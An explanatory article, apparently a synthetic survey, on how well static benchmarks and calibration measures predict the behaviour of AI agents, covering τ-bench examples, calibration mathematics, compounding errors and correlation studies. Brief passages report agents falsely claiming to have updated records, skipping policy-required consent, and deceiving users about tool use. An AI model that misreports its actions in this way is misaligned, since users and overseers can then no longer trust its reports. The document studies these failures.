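# Whether static benchmark scores and calibration predict how AI agents behave

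## What is measured, and what it would mean to predict an agent's behaviour

AI developers, and the companies and governments that choose among their products, judge language models largely by test scores, usually from static benchmarks. In a static benchmark, the model answers each of a fixed set of questions once, testers score the answers against a key, and no answer affects what the model faces later. Testers often also measure calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. But the same models increasingly work as agents that search files, run programs, change records and write to people over many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next. Researchers disagree about how well static tests predict what agents do, partly because different studies use "predict" to mean different things.

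### An exam question and a refund

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known static benchmark. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76 (a hasty subtraction gives 75). The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, the testers take the most likely letter as its answer, and the score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

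An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, receives the result, and chooses again. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and loop. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results on one task. Systems can be agents to different degrees. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider a system more of an agent the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model, rather than a fixed program, decides what happens next.

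*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. The agent can read and change the shop's database only through tools, and it has a written policy to follow. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. A successful agent identifies her, looks up the order and the prices of the alternatives, tells her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, gets her consent, and calls the tool that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card. The scoring program compares the final state of the database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages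 for the two amounts, but otherwise ignores the agent's wording. A test that puts an agent in an environment and scores the outcome is called an agentic benchmark.

A trajectory can fail even though the agent answers every question in it correctly. Another customer of the same shop wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order. The agent found the right keyboard, got his consent and made the exchange, then found the right thermostat. The second exchange returned an error because the first had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the agent passed the customer on to a human. The agent had called the tool before collecting all the items, despite a warning in the policy. A question about either product alone could not have exposed this mistake.

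Checking only the final outcome can also miss what an agent did along the way. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass a task without asking for the consent that the policy requires. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) reports that some agents claimed to have updated a record when they had never called the tool for it. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software in that study, but anyone can check this kind of finding against the recorded trajectory.

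### Confidence and how to score it

A model is calibrated if the claims it makes at 80% confidence come true 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers at mixed levels of confidence. It sorts them into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

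$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap in that group is zero, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.10.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, and so have a low ECE, by always stating the base rate, which gives no hint of which answers are wrong. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome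 (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an agent succeeds on 54 of the 60 easy tasks and 16 of the 40 hard ones, for 70 successes in all. Four forecasters would score as follows.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
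| 90% on easy tasks, 40% on hard | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 99% on easy tasks, 80% on hard | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

The forecaster in the bottom row separates easy tasks from hard ones as well as the one above it, but has a slightly worse Brier score than the forecaster that never distinguishes them. Its fault is easier to fix, because someone who knows its record can map 99% to 90% and 80% to 40%, whereas no mapping can make a constant forecast distinguish between tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that simple corrections of this kind worked well on the image and text classifiers of the time, whose calibration had worsened even as their accuracy improved. A high score on either accuracy or calibration therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

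These numbers may not carry over to agents. Calibration describes a model on a particular population of questions, so a correction that works for exam questions may be wrong for an agent handling refunds. An agent's confidence can also refer to either its next action or the whole task, and good calibration on single steps does not guarantee good calibration on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by collecting one confidence figure per task and comparing it with whether the agent completed that task.

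### Order, level and rate

A benchmark score might predict which of several models will make the best agent, how often a given agent will succeed, or how often it will do some particular thing, such as deceive a user. People use these predictions to make different decisions, and a test that predicts one of them well can be useless for predicting another.

For order, the standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). With $n$ models, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks,

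$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a quiz and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 as agents, the rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in the opposite order, so even with this high a correlation, a buyer who used the quiz to choose between two of these models would pick the worse agent one time in five.

Knowing the order of the models' scores is enough for choosing a model, but deciding whether to let it issue refunds unattended depends on its level of success. If every model loses 30 points between the quiz and the shop, the quiz predicts the order perfectly and the level badly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found something close to this when predicting agents' full results on eight agentic benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. At best, rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 however the study split the data. But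 $R^2$, the share of the differences between agents' scores that the predictions account for, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the predictions had to carry over to an unfamiliar scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, $R^2$ fell below zero, which is worse than guessing the average for every agent, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The study predicted agent results from other agent results, so it is not evidence about static tests, but it does show that predictions can get the order right and the level badly wrong.

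A method can also predict scores closely but rank models less accurately. *PACE* (2026) predicts agents' scores from 100 questions that involve no agent. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, its predictions missed by 2.09 points on average, the smallest error among four targets, but the rank correlation was also the lowest, at 0.67. On SWT-bench, another software test, the error was 5.12 points and the rank correlation 0.89. The spread of the scores presumably matters, because a two-point error can reverse the order of models with similar scores.

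Rates of particular behaviours are the hardest to measure with a question set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, including deceiving the user about tool use, and tried to estimate before release how often each would occur. They score whether the new model will do something more or less often than the old one separately from the rate itself. Some of the rates are tiny, and their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, or three cases in 100,000. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would have about a 3% chance of producing even one case, assuming its questions provoke the behaviour as often as real conversations do. That assumption is false for deception about tool use, because a model without tools has no tool use to lie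 about.

### What makes a prediction valid

The predictive validity of a test is how well its scores predict the outcome that people use it to judge. An employer might check, for example, whether scores on an aptitude test match later performance at work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, rather than of the test. A static score fairly directly supports an inference about how the model would do on further questions from the same source, provided that the model did not train on the test questions, the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Any broader inference needs extra assumptions, and evidence for them. Customers' requests are not draws from MMLU, so using an MMLU score to predict how an agent will handle refunds relies almost entirely on those extra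 assumptions.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that should draw on common sense. They ran 23 models on four well-known benchmarks and eight such tasks, such as working out what a character falsely believes. Larger models tend to do better at everything, which alone would make any two tests correlate, so the study controlled for model size and general test performance. With those controls, the benchmarks consistently improved prediction for only a few of the eight tasks. Every test was multiple choice, so validity was patchy even without a change of format or the addition of tools.

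Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which developers check whether a change in training helped, from downstream evaluation, in which someone chooses a system to put into a product. A score can be useful for the first purpose but misleading for the second.

### From fixed questions to live use

Several kinds of test fall between exam questions and work with real customers. One is a multi-turn conversation, in which the model's earlier replies become part of its input and the other party can object, mislead or change the subject. An agent that follows its policy in the first reply may depart from it by the tenth.

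A simulated environment adds tools and a state that actions change, so a mistake persists and the agent has to deal with it in later steps. But someone has to invent the environment, and they usually simplify it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests each new version of a customer-service agent in simulated conversations. The tools keep their real formats, but those that would access customer records return made-up data. A batch of 100 trajectories takes under ten minutes, and the tests have revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank still bases the decision to deploy on results with real customers.

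Williams and colleagues replay real traffic using a method they call deployment simulation. They take recorded conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. This tests the model on the true mix of requests, which the designer of a simulated shop can only guess at, and gives it fewer clues that it is in a test. But the recorded user never reacts to the new reply, and the files or web pages that a tool once returned may have changed. Replay therefore has more realistic inputs than a simulated shop but less realistic consequences, so the kinds of test cannot simply be ranked by realism.

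Live use is the only setting where users adapt to the system and refunds move real money. It has no answer key, and failures can cause real harm. Bousetouane notes that logs of live use may under-represent rare but critical risks. Deployment-like evaluation means testing with the inputs, tools, users and task lengths that the system will have in use. Tests match these conditions to very different degrees.

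### Two expectations

Some researchers expect static tests to be informative about agents because the tests draw on abilities that agents need too. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and language models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares the scores of 96 model configurations, each a leading model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks, including tests of multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. If scores are this strongly correlated, many tests are nearly redundant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark results from known ones, and when two models differ by at least five points, it ranks them correctly 92.1% of the time.

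Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half of the variation in the dominant factor, the single dimension that best summarises all twelve benchmarks. The progress is real, but a correlation across old and new models is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. Shared format may also inflate agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found cases in which tests with the same design correlated more strongly than tests of the same concept.

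The other side expects interaction to involve properties that static tests don't measure. Rabanser and colleagues list consistency over repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, the ability to recognise likely failure, and the severity of failures. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails at random a tenth of the time, but a user can plan around only the first. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Across 15 more recent models, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Model rankings can also change. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual skills that agents need, has rank correlations of only 0.44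 to 0.67 with three general tests.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different predictions. A general ability that affects performance on all the tests would largely determine how the models rank, but it could still leave unknown how often any of them falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through.

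## What theory says about moving from single answers to long tasks

A static test measures how often a model gets single answers right, while a long task requires it to get many things right in a row. The simplest theory connects the two by multiplication. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and any mistake ruins the task. Then

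$$\Pr(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

A test with questions exactly as hard as the steps would barely separate these agents, which would score 99.0% and 99.9%. If 1% of the answer key were wrong, the scores would be about 98.0% and 98.9%. The better agent would then appear to make roughly half as many errors, when it actually makes a tenth as many. Researchers call a test saturated when leading models score close to the maximum. On such a test, a small gap in scores can mean a large gap on long tasks.

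Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate, this gives a task length of about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of task models can complete is growing fast.

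If this theory were right, static scores would rank agents perfectly, because a higher $p$ gives a higher $p^n$ at every task length. They would also predict how often agents succeed if $p$ were measured precisely on the agent's own steps, but exam questions don't measure that. The chance of choosing the right tool after forty earlier actions may have little to do with the chance of answering a multiple-choice mathematics question correctly. The formula also doesn't account for agents repairing some of their mistakes, or for mistakes affecting what agents do next.

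### Mistakes that an agent can repair

How much repair helps depends on whether some errors are permanent. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step immediately repairs half of its errors and the rest are fatal, its success rate over $n$ steps is $0.995^n$, which falls towards zero as tasks get longer. But if every error stays repairable, and the agent has a chance $r$ of getting back on track at each later step, the probability of being on track settles at $r/(r+e)$ as the task gets longer, where $e$ is the error rate per step. For $r = 0.10$ and $e = 0.01$, that is 91%.

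| Agent | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% accurate, no repair | 90% | 37% |
| 99% accurate, no repair | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% accurate, repairs half its errors, the rest fatal | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% accurate, 10% chance of repair at every later step | 91% | 91% |

Over 1,000 steps, the agent in the bottom row succeeds more than twice as often as the one in the top row, although it makes ten times as many errors. So differences in how well agents repair their errors can reverse the ranking a static test would give. A static test can't measure repair, because it doesn't show the model the consequences of its answer or give it a later step to fix a mistake.

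Real agents repair many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 recorded trajectories of agents using websites and desktop applications. It identified 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents repaired without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of them, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. At these repair rates, if both Claude models made errors on 1% of steps and every unrepaired error made the task fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed on 57% of 100-step tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70%.

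However, agents sometimes complete tasks despite unrepaired errors. Among trajectories with errors, the agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repair may not explain the whole gap, since agents probably repair more errors and succeed more often on easier tasks.

Repair also depends on the environment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, notes that when models try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, their accuracy doesn't reliably improve and can get worse. An agent that clicks the wrong field does get feedback, because it sees the wrong page. But some actions can't be repaired even with feedback. In the simulated shop of τ-bench, the agent that exchanged the keyboard too early could not reopen the order to add the thermostat, even though the error message showed that something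 was wrong. A model's rate of repair can therefore differ widely from one job to another.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task in which every step is very easy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and state the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

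All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so they would have scored about the same on a test of single additions. But the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to include a mistake.

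Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

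Larger models coped better with long tasks, but not with errors planted in their history. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before each answer, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, so the difference may come from how thinking models are trained or from the absence of their earlier reasoning from the history. Thinking also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

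Most agents' work is very different from adding up numbers. Sinha and colleagues also read failed trajectories from three agentic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to determine objectively which steps in these trajectories are correct.

Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it can't reduce the share of runs with no mistakes, and it doesn't affect success when a single error is fatal. It does harm when errors can be repaired, because it keeps the agent off track for longer. In the bottom row of the table above, for example, cutting the chance of repair from 10% to 1% per step would reduce success over 100 steps from 91% to 57%.

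*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models' performance dropped by 10–42% after one mistake in the conversation and by 24–62% after five. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones.

Deleting mistakes from an agent's history can backfire when the mistakes have had effects elsewhere. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 trajectories in which an agent had stored a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured what share of the next few values ended up right. A truthful note about the mistake raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the right value, while the wrong one remained in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two edits also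 differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them. Still, an agent may rely on the record of a mistake to recognize that something needs fixing.

Even on easy, repetitive work, a model's accuracy per step may vary. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row, numbering each one and flagging any it had seen before. In 20 runs (8,000 steps), it never lost count. Its error rate at spotting repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because only the second half contained repeats of much earlier records. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. Its counting accuracy therefore depended on the surrounding text, which a test of counting alone would not include.

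### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

Multiplication is also tempting for confidence: if an agent states how sure it is of each step, the product might give its chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even when every stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Let $Y_t = 1$ if step $t$ succeeds, and let $c_t$ be the agent's confidence in that step. Step-level calibration means that

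$$\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent states. Now let $Y = 1$ if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat R(h_t)$ be an estimate of the chance of that, based on the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. Trajectory-level calibration means that

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r) = r$$

at each $t$ separately, among the trajectories that last that long. Checking each point separately stops overconfidence late in the task from cancelling out underconfidence early on.

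The proof that step-level calibration is not enough needs only a fair coin. Consider a task with two steps, both of which must succeed.

- Suppose both steps succeed if the coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated on each. The product of its confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds with probability 1/2.
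- Suppose instead that heads makes only step 1 succeed and tails makes only step 2 succeed. Each step still succeeds half the time, a confidence of 50% is still perfectly calibrated, and the product is still 1/4. But the task never succeeds.

The stated confidences are identical in the two cases, so no other way of combining them could give the right answer in both. The right answer comes from multiplying the probability that step 1 succeeds by the probability that step 2 succeeds *given that step 1 did*. That second probability is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

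The keyboard exchange is a real example of a successful step that guaranteed a later failure. One could object that such a step should count as a failure. Lin and colleagues agree that the second case disappears if a step counts as successful only when the task can still be completed afterwards. But judging a step then requires estimating how the rest of the task could go, which step-by-step confidence was meant to avoid.

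The size of the discrepancy depends on how strongly the steps correlate. If two steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, both succeed with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example, $\rho$ is 1 in the first case and -1 in the second. For a task of $T$ steps, let $p_k$ be the overall success rate at step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between success at step $k$ and such a clean record. Lin and colleagues prove that the true success rate $R$ satisfies

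$$\bigl|R-p_1p_2\cdots p_T\bigr| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T}|\rho_k|\,\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)\,(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}}.$$

If the correlations are zero, the product is exact. The result requires that no failed step can be repaired, so that the task succeeds exactly when every step does. Duan and colleagues' agents often broke that condition. The bound also weakens quickly as tasks get longer. For 20 steps with a success rate of 90% each, a correlation of about 0.13 raises the bound above 1, where it no longer rules anything out.

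When steps tend to fail together, as Lin and colleagues observed in one simulated environment, multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives too low an estimate of its success, because the failures are concentrated in fewer trajectories. If the product greatly overstates the agent's success, overconfidence about individual steps is a more likely cause than correlated failures.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that an early error, such as choosing the wrong tool, can leave an agent highly confident in a wrong result. Confidence in the last step alone is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the result is right, since that step may follow logically from the earlier error.

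### From a correct belief to a bad action

Even perfect trajectory-level calibration does not determine what an agent does with its estimate. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a customer qualifies for a refund, and 60% is the right figure. A correct refund gains 1 unit, a mistaken one costs 3, and passing the request to a human gains nothing. If the agent issues the refund, the average result is

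$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6.$$

Acting is worthwhile only when confidence is above 75%. In general, if success gains $g$ and failure costs $c$, the threshold is $c/(g+c)$.

Now suppose the agent is correctly 60% sure about half of all requests and correctly 90% sure about the other half. Acting loses 0.6 on average at 60% and gains 0.6 at 90%. An agent that always acts therefore breaks even, while one that acts only above the threshold gains 0.3 per request. If both use the same model, their judgements about who qualifies have identical accuracy, ECE, AUROC and Brier scores, so a buyer could not use these measures to choose between them.

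The harm from an error can also change from step to step. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. The two errors may be equally likely, but it is more important to stop the agent before it sends the email. They therefore recommend estimating how much better the expected outcome would be if someone stepped in than if the agent carried on, which a calibration score does not measure.

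### Why static scores should still carry information

There is also a theoretical argument in favour of static tests. Suppose that a general ability $g$ contributes to a model's static score $S$ and to its score as an agent $A$:

$$S = a\,g + u, \qquad A = b\,g + v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects each score and are independent of $g$ and of each other. If $S$, $A$ and $g$ are all scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is $ab$. With $a = b = 0.9$, it is 0.81. As long as both weights are positive, the static score must carry some information about the agent, however little the two tests look alike. If several abilities are at work, the correlation is a sum of such products.

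The complications described above might even depend on the same ability. The newer Claude model in Duan and colleagues' study was better at repairing errors, and the larger models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment kept the total correct for longer. If models that know more are also better at recovering from mistakes, a static score can predict recovery without measuring it. A strong shared ability would produce high correlations across benchmarks, like those Zhu found.

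But the argument works best for ranking models that differ a lot. Halving the spread of ability among the candidates, with everything else unchanged, would lower the correlation from 0.81 to 0.52. Saturation also lowers the correlation, because the remaining differences in static scores are mostly noise. Correlation also doesn't measure absolute performance, and for a specific behaviour, such as falsely reporting a refund, $b$ could be close to zero or negative.

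### What theory alone cannot settle

These models do not establish how often agents repair errors, how strongly their steps correlate or how much a shared ability contributes. A recent dispute shows that even the basic pattern of failure is hard to infer from results on whole tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) restates the formula $p^n$ in terms of time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human, it has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. The longest tasks that it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. This roughly fitted data from the research organisation METR, which compares agents' success on software tasks with the time humans need for them. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability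 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% length at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% length. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), concluding that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step on easy tasks and 80% accurate on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. It completes 51% of 10-step tasks. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, it would complete 26% of 20-step tasks, but it completes 41%, because almost all its successes at that length are on easy tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable during a task, although its failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao proves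 that the curves METR fits to its data can often arise equally well from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

Running the same tasks repeatedly can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. They must differ if an agent nearly always succeeds on some and nearly always fails on others. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For the five leading models in one of METR's two data releases, the results suggested that failure rates rise, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. Those results could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human working time does not capture. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart would require experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

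## Correlations between static scores and agent scores across models

The most direct way to check whether static scores predict agent scores is to measure both on the same models and see how well they correlate. Such studies have found results ranging from negative correlations to rank correlations of about 0.9. Much of the disagreement comes from which models they compare, whether they use a benchmark's overall score or selected questions, and what the questions are about.

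### Weak and negative correlations

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of base models predict how well the finished models perform as agents. They studied 12 models, ten of them from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. They used the base versions' scores on five static benchmarks: MMLU and BBH for knowledge, EvalPlus for writing short programs, and GSM8K and MATH for mathematics. For the finished versions, they used scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (where agents work through a command line), and the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench).

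The correlations between static scores and agent scores were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, yet their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, but all three were about equally good at repairing software. Model rankings were more consistent across the agentic benchmarks. GLM-4.5, for example, ranked near the top on all of them.

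However, the two scores in each pair come from different versions of the model, one before post-training and one after, and developers may include very different amounts of practice at agent work in post-training. The study therefore shows that a base model's scores are a poor guide to how its post-trained version will perform as an agent, but not that a finished model's static scores are a poor guide to its own performance as an agent. The scores also came from developers' own reports, which lacked some results and did not always use the same scaffold. With only 12 models, a measured correlation of -0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.4, so the study can't establish that the correlation is negative.

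*AgentVQA* compares static tests only with one another, although it concludes that general tests do not reliably predict competence as an agent. It is a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions about scenes from an agent's work, such as a phone screen or a robot's view. In some questions, for example, the model chooses which action should come next. The test's rank correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (questions about charts). Model rankings also differed between the general tests. Qwen3.8 27B, for instance, came first on GPQA-Diamond and sixth on MMMU-Pro. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the study used only 150 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 250 from each of the others. An accuracy of 80% on 150 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough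 to change the order of models with similar scores.

### Predicting agents' scores from 100 chosen questions

*PACE* tests whether static benchmarks contain questions that are more informative about agent performance than the benchmarks' overall scores. It compares 14 leading models, seven from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and seven from Chinese companies. The study uses each model's results on 44,238 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks to predict its scores on four agentic benchmarks, which all use the same scaffold.

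1. Set one model aside, and use only the other 13 until step 5.
2. For each question in the pool, calculate its relevance, which is the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on that question and their scores as agents, ignoring the sign. A question that better agents tend to get wrong is therefore as relevant as one they tend to get right.
3. Choose 100 questions. Some are simply the most relevant. The others have the highest product of relevance and leverage, which measures how much a question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
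4. Run a regression on each of these two groups of questions, to find the weights that best turn the 13 models' answers into their agent scores. Combine the two regressions into one prediction.
5. Use the model set aside as a test: predict its agent score from its answers to the 100 questions, and compare the prediction with its real score.
6. Repeat with each of the other models set aside in turn.

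Averaged over the four agentic benchmarks, the predictions were off by 3.80 points and had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the real scores. A variant that compares two models at a time picked the better agent in 84% of pairs. All this cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

The regressions use many versions of each agent score, calculated from random resamples of the benchmark's tasks, so that the weights depend less on a few lucky results. Without this resampling, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.67 to 0.39. The method also tunes the split of the 100 questions between the two groups and the weight each group gets. If this tuning relied on the same 14 held-out predictions, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated.

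### Whether the predictions beat a guess

An average error of 3.80 points is impressive only if agents' scores differ by much more than that. One way to judge it is to compare it with the error from guessing that each model will match the average of the others. *PACE* does not include this comparison, but it does test Lasso, a standard form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. As the penalty grows, Lasso ignores more questions and its predictions approach the average. At the heaviest penalty in the study, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the real scores and missed by 7.49 points on average. By this rough standard, the chosen questions cut the error by about half.

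The improvement varies between benchmarks. This table compares the method with Lasso at whichever penalty gave the smallest error on each benchmark.

| Agentic benchmark | *PACE*: error in points | Lasso: error in points | *PACE*: rank correlation | Lasso: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.77 | 8.62 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.09 | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
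| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with images) | 2.23 | 3.53 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 | 7.77 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

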